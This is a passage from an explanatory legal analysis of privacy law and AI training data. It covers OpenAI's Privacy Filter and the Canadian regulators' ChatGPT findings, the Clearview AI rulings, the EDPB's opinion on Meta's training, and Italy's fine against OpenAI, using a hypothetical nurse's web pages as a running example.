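In April 2026, two weeks before the regulators reported, OpenAI released a downloadable detector called Privacy Filter and said it used a fine-tuned version itself. The regulators did not name the tool in their findings, but it is probably a version of Privacy Filter, because the figures are very close. OpenAI (2026) reports 98% recall on the same benchmark in the model card, a technical description of the release. Precision, the share of flagged items that were personal details, was 94%, or 97% after corrections to the benchmark's labels.

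3–6% of the items that Privacy Filter flagged were mistakes. This matches the "false positive rate" that OpenAI gave the regulators, so that rate is probably a share of flagged items, not of all text. However, OpenAI says it did not train Privacy Filter on the benchmark's training data, while the regulators describe fine-tuning on part of the benchmark.

The model card is also relevant to the claim that OpenAI could have trained its older models less invasively. OpenAI labeled some of Privacy Filter's training data with a model from the GPT-5 family, which did not exist when the company trained GPT-3.5, so it could not have built the tool in the same way then. But it was already running another company's filter over the user chats in its fine-tuning data, and it could have tried a similar filter on web pages.

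#### Other tests

Privacy Filter does worse on other kinds of text. OpenAI measured a recall of about 80% on synthetic medical and legal questions before fine-tuning. In a stress test with short English sentences, it caught only 41% of private addresses, even when a clue to what they were came immediately before them.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the public version of the tool on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning. Recall was between 70% and 85% on most of the personal-data sets, and the tool performed worst on names and addresses. Uppala counted an item as found only if the tool marked its exact beginning and end, so a partly masked address counted as a miss.

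Both of those tests relied largely on synthetic text. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 300 real notes from a Dutch-language hospital. A detector they identify only as OpenAI's found 72.1% of the identifying text, while a model they had trained on other notes from the same hospital found 98.9%. On 100 notes from a general practice, OpenAI's detector also removed 11% of the text that did not identify anyone.

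Nobody outside OpenAI has tested its internal version on web pages, which differ a lot from Dutch medical notes. Fine-tuning can also improve recall greatly, as when OpenAI raised it from 80% to 96% on the medical and legal set with a tenth of the training examples. Still, the results suggest that 98–99% is close to a best case. At 80% recall, the imaginary corpus would keep 200 million identifiers instead of 10–20 million. Ruth has particular reason to worry, because the public version often misses details like her address.

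Even if masking worked perfectly and removed Ruth's name, her blog post would still describe a nurse with Crohn's disease, and someone who knows her might recognise the details. Removing some people's data can also make a model more likely to reproduce other people's, according to research on extraction attacks.

### Why the regulators reached different outcomes

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they differed on whether its later measures had fixed the problem.

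The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada declared the federal case "well-founded and conditionally resolved". It reasoned that masking and trained refusals had greatly reduced the risk, and that people now know enough about ChatGPT to expect developers to train on public pages. OpenAI can therefore rely on implied consent for future models, even though some information about private individuals will still get through, including what other people post about them. In return, OpenAI must maintain and improve its safeguards. It also promised to publish a blog post for Canadians that explains more clearly that it trains on sources such as blogs and other public posts.

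The regulators had first asked for much more. In their preliminary recommendations, they asked OpenAI to stop collecting data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums. They also asked it to remove from its models any information it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. The federal regulator accepted masking instead, based on the company's own test results.

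The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta left the consent issue unresolved because their statutes define more precisely when a company may treat someone as having consented. Apart from a rule for insurance and similar plans, the person must have voluntarily given the company the information for the purpose in question, or the company must have notified her and given her a reasonable chance to refuse. Ruth has never given OpenAI any of her pages, and OpenAI has never notified her. Better masking and a better-informed public do not change either fact. The two regulators drew no conclusion about OpenAI's newer models, which they had not examined.

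Quebec's law requires a company that collects personal information directly from someone to tell them why. A company that gets the information from somebody else generally needs the person's consent. The Quebec regulator thought that a reasonable, well-informed person who posts about themselves online knows that others may use the information for legitimate purposes. But it expected OpenAI to check how each source had informed people, and to exclude a third party's post if it doubted that the person described had consented. OpenAI could not show that it had made these checks.

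OpenAI also relied on an exclusion in Quebec's law for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public. It wanted a reading broad enough to cover the training of general-purpose models. The regulator applied a test from earlier court decisions, under which journalism:

- aims to inform a community about issues it values;
- involves some original production;
- follows a discipline meant to produce an accurate and fair account.

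Articles from recognised news publishers may pass this test, but the web as a whole does not. ChatGPT's answers also fail it, because they respond to one user's question, come from statistical patterns instead of editorial judgment, and may be wrong. OpenAI argued that freedom of expression called for a wider reading. The Quebec regulator replied that it had no discretion to balance competing values when interpreting a legal provision. The other three regulators had taken freedom of expression into account when they judged whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate.

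The same masking tool therefore satisfied the federal regulator but could not satisfy British Columbia or Alberta because of the wording of their consent rules, not their exceptions for public data. It is unclear how much Canadian law influenced OpenAI's decision to develop the tool. OpenAI told the regulators about it in response to their preliminary findings, but has said publicly that it developed Privacy Filter to raise the standard of privacy protection. If OpenAI uses the same masked training data for ChatGPT everywhere, the tool protects a Californian whose pages fall outside her state's law as much as it protects a Canadian.

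### What ChatGPT reveals, and what people can ask for

OpenAI told the regulators that its models were unlikely to reveal much about private individuals, who appear rarely in the training data. It said that in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 had blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time. OpenAI gave the regulators nothing to corroborate these figures, and it had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

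The regulators asked GPT-3.5, which could not search the web, and GPT-4 with web search the same questions. GPT-4 disclosed more personal information. Search may not fully explain this, because the two models differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the concern that a model can retrieve through search what its developer kept out of training.

OpenAI had not measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. In its tests on general subjects such as history and mathematics, GPT-4 was 70–80% accurate and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. When the regulators tested ChatGPT in their laboratory, it wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. OpenAI later tested several newer models on questions about people, without web search. Their accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41%.

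GPT-5-Thinking, a more recent model, did much better on a different test, writing short biographies with an error rate of 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it. However, the subjects were notable people, and a model has far more text to draw on for them than for a nurse mentioned on five web pages.

Ruth would find it hard to learn what OpenAI holds about her. The company gives people access to training data only if it can tie the data to them alone, for instance through an email address or phone number. If it has only a name that others may share, it will say just whether the name appears in the data. It told the regulators that it has no index of people to search, and that a wider search could expose somebody else's information.

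If ChatGPT gets a fact about someone wrong, OpenAI may adjust the model or block the answer. It can now also make the model more likely to search the web when a user asks about a person who has requested a correction. That should help if current web pages about the person are accurate. In Ruth's case, the search could lead the model to the neighbour's post.

Canadian privacy law has no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and a company should delete information that it has no legal basis to keep. OpenAI handles deletion requests by using its blocklist and filtering the information out of future training. It may refuse if the person is a public figure, which it judges by whether they have a significant online presence, generally a Wikipedia page. It is especially likely to refuse if the information is part of their public persona, such as a subject they have been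 vocal about.

Ruth has no Wikipedia page, so this test should treat her as a private individual even though a newspaper has quoted her. The test is easy to apply but crude, since some people have a page only because of one event they did not choose. The regulators did not have enough evidence to judge how well it works. OpenAI can now block one detail about a public figure and still answer other questions about them, which makes the test's consequences less all-or-nothing.

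OpenAI also keeps the raw, unmasked pages so that it can repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. These may include pages that their authors have since taken down. The federal regulator accepted that OpenAI may keep old datasets in a locked archive, provided that people's rights still apply to them. Quebec's regulator recommended that OpenAI anonymise the personal information once it has served its original purpose.

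### Objections to the findings

OpenAI argued throughout that the regulators should read the laws flexibly, because their drafters may not have had this technology in mind. The regulators replied that the laws are technology-neutral and that only legislatures can rewrite them. ITIF's *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent*, also from May 2026, develops several of the company's objections. The think tank accepts that the federal regulator applied the definition of "publicly available" as written, so on that point it objects to the law itself.

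ITIF is right that express consent is unworkable, since no developer could get it from the billions of people mentioned on the web. Its suggestion that Canada has effectively banned advanced models does not follow, because the federal regulator accepted implied consent once OpenAI had reduced the risks. ITIF's objection is much stronger for British Columbia and Alberta, where it is hard to see how a developer that trains on scraped pages could meet the statutory conditions.

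ITIF also objects to the weight that the regulators gave to novelty. It argues that search engines and spam filters used data in ways that few people expected at first, and that a rule allowing only familiar uses would hold back new technology. It adds that the federal regulator penalised OpenAI for being early, then let later developers benefit from the public awareness that ChatGPT had created. This criticism has some merit, because growing familiarity with ChatGPT does not protect the people whose information is in the training data. But the federal outcome also depended on masking and refusals, which do protect them, so ITIF is wrong to say that the regulator failed to engage with OpenAI's safeguards.

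In its last objection, ITIF asks how much harm training a model on a page adds if a search engine already shows that page to anyone who looks. The regulators had pointed to several differences, including false statements about people and the loss of control over deleted posts, but they did not measure how much harm each one adds. OpenAI had told them that a web search would generally turn up more about a private individual than a question to ChatGPT would. The regulators declined to comment on what search engines reveal because search engines were outside the investigation.

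## Clearview AI: free-speech challenges to a narrow exemption

A year before Canada's regulators reported on ChatGPT, an Alberta court struck out part of that province's definition of publicly available information because it restricted freedom of expression too much. Clearview AI, which brought the case, sells software that identifies people from photographs. It gets its data much as the developers of language models do, by scraping the open web without asking anyone. It challenged the same kind of short list that kept most of OpenAI's training data outside the consent exception. The question is whether a government may keep such an exemption narrow. If the Canadian constitution requires a broad one, legislatures lose much of their power to give Ruth Hallam a say over who copies her pages.

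### How face search works

In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, a British Columbia Court of Appeal judgment, Iyer (2026) describes how Clearview collects and matches pictures of faces. Its crawler looks for faces on sites such as YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, and copies each picture along with the title, description and address of its page. Software then measures the face and turns the measurements into a faceprint. When a customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph, the software returns stored pictures with matching faceprints and links to their sources.

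Suppose the newspaper had printed a photograph of Ruth with its story about her ward. A police officer could upload a still of her from a shop's security camera to Clearview, get the newspaper photograph back and follow the link to her name and workplace. An ordinary search engine would be little use without a name to type in.

Clearview's database held about three billion images when Canada's regulators began investigating in early 2020, and an Australian tribunal put the number at 30 billion in 2023. Clearview keeps a faceprint even after the original photograph is no longer online.

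The four regulators that later investigated OpenAI concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken their laws, finding that it had neither consent nor a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Clearview had already stopped selling in Canada, but it said that it could not stop collecting Canadians' faces or delete the ones it had. During litigation in Illinois, however, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of them. According to Iyer, it told British Columbia's regulator that it could not do the same there, without explaining why. The three provincial regulators, which can issue orders, unlike their federal counterpart, then ordered Clearview to stop and to delete the data. Clearview challenged all three orders in court.

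### The Alberta decision, step by step

In his ruling of 8 May 2025, Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta first considered what the exception meant. Alberta's regulation waived consent for information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", if it was reasonable to assume that the person described had provided it. Clearview argued that "not limited to" meant the exception could cover social media. The regulator disagreed, and Feasby found the regulator's reading reasonable. McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King’s Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives his two reasons. Privacy rights have a quasi-constitutional status, which supports reading exceptions to them narrowly. The general word "publication" also takes its meaning from the examples listed with it, which usually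 have an editor and are for sale.

Clearview lost on its claim that the exception covered social media. The consent rule therefore restricted its scraping there, which gave the company its constitutional argument.

The argument begins with the claim that scraping can be a form of expression, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. Feasby accepted that a bot copying photographs expresses nothing by itself, but Clearview needs the photographs to give its customers information. The Supreme Court of Canada had already held, in *R v Sharpe* (2001), that the Charter protects the possession of expressive material because of its close connection with thought and opinion. Feasby extended this to gathering material, holding that the Charter may protect scraping when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning". Sookman (2025), a lawyer who welcomed the decision,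 reproduces this passage and much of the judgment.

This standard is easy to meet. Almost any product built from scraped data gives its users some information, and a chatbot that answers in sentences meets the standard more easily than a tool that returns matching faces. Clearview's case was complicated because the company had left Canada and was arguably expressing itself elsewhere. Feasby answered that it had done business in Alberta before and could come back.

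The law's limit on this expression was then easy to show, because Clearview needed consent to scrape Albertans' social media photographs and had no practical way to ask for it.

A limit on expression can still be lawful in Canada if the government justifies it under the test from *R v Oakes* (1986). The limit must serve a pressing objective, have a rational connection to it, restrict the right no more than necessary and do more good than harm. Clearview conceded the first two points, following a Supreme Court case about a union that had filmed people crossing its picket line. The court in that case accepted that giving people control over their information is a pressing objective but still found Alberta's act too broad. The regulator argued that commercial expression deserves less protection. Feasby did not assume that commercial expression had low value, though he thought proportionate regulation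 of it would often be appropriate.

The decisive point was that a search engine such as Google needed consent on the same terms as Clearview, because the exception depended on where information came from, not how it was used. Feasby found that Google collects, uses and discloses personal information when it indexes the web. Under the regulator's reading, Google could not keep an index of images of people in Alberta unless every one of them agreed. The regulator pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index, but Feasby replied that an opt-out does not satisfy a law that requires consent in advance.

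He concluded that the rule was broader than Alberta could justify. It restricted a service that people rely on to find information, and a reasonable person who posts without privacy settings expects search engines to find the post. He accepted that requiring consent supports people's autonomy and dignity, but thought the damage to search outweighed this benefit.

Clearview won this part of the case because of the rule's effect on Google. The *Oakes* test allows this because it weighs a restriction's effects on everyone, and the effect on the company in court is only an illustration. Feasby therefore never had to find that Alberta was wrong to require consent for face search.

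### What the court changed and what it left

Feasby struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" now has what he called its ordinary meaning, "something that has been intentionally made public". He blamed the problem on a list that nobody had updated since 2003, before Facebook existed, and noted that the government could easily amend the regulation if it disliked the result.

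Clearview still lost the case. Alberta's act separately requires that an organisation use personal information only for reasonable purposes, whether or not it needs consent. Feasby called the consent and reasonable-purpose rules a "belt and suspenders", and he loosened only the consent rule. Clearview said its purpose was to help police forces with legitimate investigations, but Feasby accepted the regulator's description of it as a private company's identification and surveillance of people for commercial ends. He upheld the finding that this purpose was unreasonable, because Clearview had indiscriminately scraped images of millions of people's faces, including children's, for reasons unrelated to why they were posted and at a risk of serious harm. He also upheld the order, rejecting Clearview's objection that it could not tell which faces were Albertans', because a company cannot excuse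 itself by running its business in a way that makes compliance impossible.

The ruling therefore widened an exception to the consent requirement without excluding the information from the law altogether. For Ruth in Alberta, it changes the treatment of only one of the five pages. Using her blog post previously required her consent because the post was unlike a magazine or newspaper. It now counts as a publication, so a developer with a reasonable purpose may use it without asking her. What she told the newspaper reporter already qualified for the exception. The neighbour's forum post still does not qualify, because Ruth did not provide the information in it. The eviction record and the people-search listing fail for the same reason, unless they fit one of the regulation's other categories, which Feasby did not change.

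In one sentence that seems to go further, Feasby wrote that personal information posted without privacy settings is a publication and needs no consent. Read alone, that sentence would cover the neighbour's post, but he did not strike out the condition about who provided the information. Blakes, another law firm, describes the wider exception as covering what individuals publish themselves online. Scassa takes a similar view in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* and calls the ruling only a partial solution, because the web is full of gossip, accusations and party photographs that the people concerned never posted.

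For a language model, that condition may matter more than the words Feasby removed. A crawler collects both blogs and forum threads. A developer could reasonably assume that a first-person blog about living with Crohn's disease came from its author, but could not assume the same of a forum thread.

The ruling also moves the decision from the person to the regulator. A consent rule gives Ruth a say before anyone copies her page, while a rule about reasonable purposes protects her only after a regulator has investigated. Clearview's collection grew roughly tenfold between the start of the Canadian investigation and 2023. But no developer could ask everyone on the web for consent, so in practice Ruth would never be asked, even under a strict consent rule.

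### British Columbia: the same result without the constitutional question

On 18 February 2026 three judges of the British Columbia Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal there. They decided that:

- the province's privacy act applies to Clearview, even though it is an American company that no longer sells its service in the province;
- the regulator had reasonably found that social media is not "publicly available" and that Clearview's purpose was not a reasonable one;
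- the regulator's order was reasonable and enforceable.

The first point applies well beyond face search. Clearview scrapes images without regard to where people are and could not exclude British Columbia, so the court considered access to the province essential to its business. A foreign developer that scrapes the whole web would have trouble distinguishing its case from Clearview's, even if it blocked Canadian customers.

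The appeal judges agreed with the lower court that social media differs from newspapers and books for the purposes of the exception. According to Deeth Williams Wall, a law firm that has compared the rulings, the lower court relied on users' direct control over their accounts and their ability to publish or remove posts at any time. The appeal court also rejected the idea that exceptions to consent give companies a right of their own to be weighed against privacy. It said the act "balances a need with a right".

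The court did not decide whether the narrow exception violates freedom of expression, an argument Clearview had chosen not to pursue in the lower court. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) reports that the appeal judges held only that the regulator's failure to address the Charter did not make its decision unreasonable. The remark about needs and rights interprets the province's statute, and it would carry less weight in a Charter case, where the company could assert a right of its own.

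Scassa traces the split between the provinces to the phrase "including, but not limited to", which only Alberta's regulation contained. Clearview's choice of arguments seems to explain the split better. The phrase helped Clearview argue about what the exception meant, but Feasby's reasoning about Google would apply to any list of sources that leaves out most of the web, including the federal list.

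If a court did apply Feasby's remedy in British Columbia, the effect could be much greater than in Alberta. British Columbia's rule for publications, as Iyer quotes it, does not require that the person described provided the information. The neighbour intentionally made his forum post public, so it would count as a publication, and a developer with a reasonable purpose would not need Ruth's consent to use it.

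Both rulings may still change. The Alberta Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 9 October 2026, according to the provincial regulator's case page, Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021). It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and no decision seems to have been published by early December. Clearview also applied on 20 April for the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case. By the start of June, the parties had filed their arguments but the court had not ruled on whether to take the case, according to the docket, Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). Quebec's courts had not decided Clearview's challenge by the spring of 2026.

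### Is a language model more like Google or Clearview?

In Alberta, anyone with a reasonable purpose can use the wider exception, so a developer does not have to resemble a search engine. The comparison with search engines still matters for deciding whether training is a reasonable purpose, and whether a government that rewrote its exception to protect search would also have to protect training.

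| | Search engine | Clearview | Language model without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company makes from a page | An index entry | A faceprint, stored with the photograph and link | Small changes to the model's weights |
| What a user receives | A link to the page | Matching photographs with links | New text, which may be false |
| After someone deletes the page | The entry disappears when the index updates | The faceprint remains | What the model learned remains |
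| Can a website opt out? | Yes | No | Yes, with some developers, for future training |

Scassa makes the best case for treating a model like a search engine, arguing that huge numbers of people use generative AI, that search engines now include it, and that requiring consent for everything on the web is impractical. Scassa thinks it entirely possible that Feasby would find training both within the exception and reasonable. Sookman is more confident and reads the judgment as strongly suggesting that developers may train on what people have made public about themselves. The ChatGPT investigation later gave this view some support, because the regulators who had rejected Clearview's purpose outright accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose.

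The case against treating AI training like search indexing starts from Feasby's own reasons for excusing search engines. He reasoned that people who post openly expect indexing and sometimes want it, and that an index helps others find what they wrote. When OpenAI cited the ruling, the regulators replied that people who had posted years before ChatGPT had no such expectation about training. A trained model also differs from a search index because, like Clearview's database, it retains information from a post after the post is deleted.

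A chatbot works much like a search engine when it looks up a live page and links to it, and Feasby's reasons apply with little change. They apply less well to pretraining. Clearview is also a poor match for pretraining, because it sets out to identify individuals and files every face so that customers can find it, whereas a developer wants varied text and has no index of the people in it.

Feasby held that widespread social practice can affect which uses count as reasonable, so training could become easier to defend simply because it has become common. The federal regulator reasoned similarly when it accepted implied consent for OpenAI's future models.

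A government could avoid much of this argument by basing the exception on how the data is used. It could let search engines index public pages without consent, keep the consent requirement for face search, and decide separately about AI training. That would meet Feasby's objection about Google, though a developer could still argue that the remaining rule restricted its own expression too much. Deeth Williams Wall favours an approach based on purpose. Scassa would prefer something like Europe's "legitimate interests" basis, combined with duties such as assessing risks in advance.

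Even if the search-engine comparison were fully accepted, developers would still have obligations. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove particular search results, after the company had refused to do so.

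## European Union: Meta's training on public posts

Most AI training in the European Union already relies on "legitimate interests", the legal ground that Scassa would like Canada to adopt. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so a developer that copies Ruth Hallam's five pages must be able to prove that it has a legal ground, and whether a page is public is one of several considerations. In 2025 a German court examined this approach in detail, after Meta announced that it would train AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users.

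### The balancing test for AI models

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Irish regulator leads many European cases against US technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides national regulators but leaves individual cases to them.

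The opinion adds detail to the test's three steps. First, a developer must name a lawful interest, describe it precisely and show that it is real and not speculative. The EDPB gives building a chatbot as an example of such an interest, so most developers should pass this step.

The developer must also need the personal data. It fails this requirement if it could reach the same goal with a model trained on no personal data. Otherwise the regulator considers whether the amount of data is proportionate and whether a less intrusive method exists. Masking the data can help the developer meet these conditions, and the EDPB says replacing real names with fake ones may be particularly appropriate for language models.

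The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the effects on the people in the data. Financial and location data count heavily, as does indiscriminate scraping. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB wants regulators to consider whether people published the data themselves, whether they have any relationship with the developer, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether they know the page exists. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people should have expected training.

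If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards, but those the law already requires do not count. It could leave out certain sites, wait between collecting and training so that people have time to act, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. Such an opt-out goes further than the GDPR's right to object, under which Ruth must give grounds relating to her particular situation and the developer may refuse if it has compelling reasons.

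The GDPR also generally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from somebody else, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. A developer with billions of pages will want to use this exception, but the EDPB insists that the developer meet all the conditions for it.

### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to running a model that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would call anonymous. To qualify, the risk that someone could extract personal data from the model, either by examining it directly or by asking it questions, must be insignificant for each person in the training data. The regulator must consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model that reveals one person's address in answer to an ordinary question is therefore not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

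The EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case whether a language model stores personal data, whereas the Hamburg regulator's preliminary view is that language models don't. The EDPB also wants regulators to expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. It warns that withstanding known attacks doesn't show that a model can withstand others.

Anonymity matters most when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators should count the unlawful training against the company when they judge its current use of the model. A different company that adopts the model should have checked where the data came from, for example whether it came from a breach or a court had already found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training does not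 make later use of the model unlawful.

Regulators can still punish the training itself by fining the developer or ordering it to erase some or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. The rule on anonymous models gives developers a good reason to remove personal data, but it also means a company could scrape that data unlawfully, remove it afterwards and keep most of the benefit.

### Sensitive data that people publish themselves

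The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This is the closest the GDPR comes to an exemption for public data, but it lifts only this prohibition, so the developer still has to pass the balancing test.

The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly. The person must have intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to open the information to the general public. Ruth's blog post about Crohn's disease probably qualifies. If the neighbour had mentioned her illness in his forum post, the exception would not cover his disclosure, because only Ruth can waive her own protection. A developer could argue that Ruth had already published the diagnosis, but it would have to link his post to her blog to know that.

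Two other rules from the Court of Justice make the prohibition much wider than it first appears. Health data includes anything from which someone could infer a condition, so a remark that Ruth parks badly after her hospital infusions would count. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data for advertising, the court ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, a single sensitive item without an exception brings the whole set under the prohibition. Every large web corpus contains such items, so the rule, applied literally, would prohibit developers from collecting these corpora.

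### Ruth's five pages

The table sorts Ruth's pages under the EDPB's criteria, assuming the developer has added no safeguards. The entries are estimates, because the balancing test depends on the details of each case.

| Page | Balancing test | Prohibition on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post about Crohn's disease | Leans towards the developer: Ruth published it | Applies, but the exception probably lifts it |
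| Court record of the eviction | Uncertain: an official record, but old and damaging | Does not apply |
| Neighbour's forum post | Leans towards Ruth: she may not know it exists | Applies only if the post reveals something like her health |
| People-search listing | Leans towards Ruth | Usually does not apply |
| Newspaper story | Leans towards the developer for what she told the reporter | Does not apply |

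All five pages remain personal data, so Ruth can ask the developer for access, correction or deletion whether or not the balance of interests favors the developer. In California she loses these rights over at least three of the pages. EU countries exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR, but the exemption protects the newspaper, not a developer that copies its story.

A developer that masked her name and address well could probably justify using even the forum post. The test is therefore flexible, but its results are hard to predict.

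### Meta's plan, and the pause

Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language model on data from adult users in Europe. On 10 June it announced that it would start on 26 June. The Irish regulator and consumer groups objected, and Meta postponed the plan. The regulator then asked for the EDPB opinion so that all EU countries would apply the same rules.

After the opinion came out, Meta submitted a revised plan. The Irish regulator collected comments from its counterparts in other countries and recommended further protections. Meta added a right to object and software that removes identifying details. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

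On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May. It planned to use public posts, comments, photos, videos and audio from adults' accounts, including activity in public groups and reviews on Facebook's marketplace. It also planned to use people's conversations with its AI features. Users had about six weeks to object.

The Hamburg data protection authority began urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against the use of public posts, but did not challenge the use of conversations with Meta's AI.

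### Why the Cologne court let Meta proceed

The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, the day after the hearing. German courts carry out only a summary review in urgent cases, and Meta had to show only that the facts it relied on were more likely true than not.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant that understands regional language and customs. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could use synthetic or anonymous data, or only people's conversations with its AI, and that Meta had to justify using each item of data. The court found no reliable alternative that would work as well. It also reasoned that if the law allows AI training on the basis of legitimate interests at all, courts should not impose conditions that no developer can meet.

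In the balancing test, the court gave weight to the posts already being visible to anyone and findable with a search engine. It reasoned that training would therefore rarely cause new social or professional harm by disclosing them. The court acknowledged that models can memorize and reproduce personal data and that Meta had only a limited ability to remove it later. But it thought information that appeared only once would probably disappear in the mass of data. It declined to consider most of the harm the finished model might cause, such as spreading disinformation, because that harm was not foreseeable enough and people could bring separate cases about it.

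The court held that people who posted from 26 June 2024 onwards should have expected Meta to train AI on their posts, because the company had announced it. The Hamburg regulator told the court that it would set this cutoff closer to 27 May 2025. For posts made before 26 June 2024, Meta had not shown that users expected such training, but the court found that the right to object protected users well enough. Users could also make their posts private.

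The date therefore made little difference to the outcome. An announcement is also a weak basis for expectations, because the EDPB warns that informing people is not enough by itself. But Meta's in-app and email notices gave users a real chance to act, which OpenAI never gave the people whose pages it scraped.

#### Posts about other people

The hardest part of the case concerned people who appear in somebody else's post. If Ruth's neighbour had put his complaint in a public Facebook group, he could have objected to its use or made it private, but Ruth could have done neither, with or without an account. Nobody could object on behalf of an institution's page, such as a school's. The court recognised both gaps but still found that Meta's interest prevailed, because Meta removed some identifying details and did not organise the data by person, and because the risk to any one individual was small.

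Sensitive data about people other than the poster was a bigger legal obstacle. The court agreed that the training data would contain such data, that the exception for data people make public themselves didn't cover it, and that the Court of Justice had applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to datasets that mix it with other data. The court still held that when a developer is not looking for sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only after the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

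The judges based this on a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice had treated search engines similarly. They argued that EU lawmakers could not have meant to make training on vast amounts of data impossible, because they wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that developers train this way. The judges also found that the 2023 ruling did not govern this case, because it concerned personalised advertising.

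This is the least convincing part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link when Ruth complains, but Meta cannot easily take her diagnosis out of a model's weights. She also has to know about the neighbour's post before she can complain. The Court of Justice had already refused to make the prohibition depend on whether a company was looking for sensitive data. The Cologne judges said the question might have to go to that court in full proceedings, but they could not refer it during an urgent case.

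The practical argument behind their reasoning is still strong, because the rule, read literally, would make nearly all web-scale training unlawful. Arguably, legislators should choose between that result and a weaker prohibition.

#### What the ruling means for scraping

Taylor Wessing (2025) regards the court's reasons as important for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. They are much less helpful to developers that scrape other people's sites. The court said that scraping would intrude further on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not work there. It also refused to judge what people should expect by the industry's habit of scraping. A developer with no connection to Ruth could use the court's argument about sensitive data, but not the argument based on notices and an easy way to object.

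Critics such as the privacy group noyb argued that Meta could have asked its users for consent because it is in direct contact with them. This is a serious objection to the court's finding that Meta needed to use the data without consent, although consent from account holders would not have covered the people they write about.

The Cologne decision is final, but the parties can still bring full proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The Hamburg regulator dropped its own case soon afterwards. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction against Meta because the request was not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Ireland's regulator had opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Other European complaints concern false statements in ChatGPT's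 output, not whether its developer was allowed to use the data.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The Italian regulator, the Garante, acted much earlier than most. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April on condition that OpenAI adopt a list of measures. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

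On training, it found only that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it started. It did not rule that scraping is illegal. The other findings concerned the unreported breach, an inadequate privacy policy, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to carry out an earlier information campaign.

On 18 March 2026 the Rome court hearing OpenAI's challenge annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads cases that affect several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged violations.

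The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on EDPB guidance that any case still pending moves to the new lead regulator. It reasoned that jurisdiction should not depend on whether a violation had ended, because a court would then have to examine the merits just to decide who could hear the case.

The judge did not consider OpenAI's other arguments, including its challenge to the finding on training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the Garante lost on procedure but that in practice this amounts to losing on the merits. PPC Land reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga have criticised the ruling. The ruling allows a company to move a pending case to another country by setting up an office there,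 and it leaves the legality of OpenAI's early training undecided.

### The Digital Omnibus

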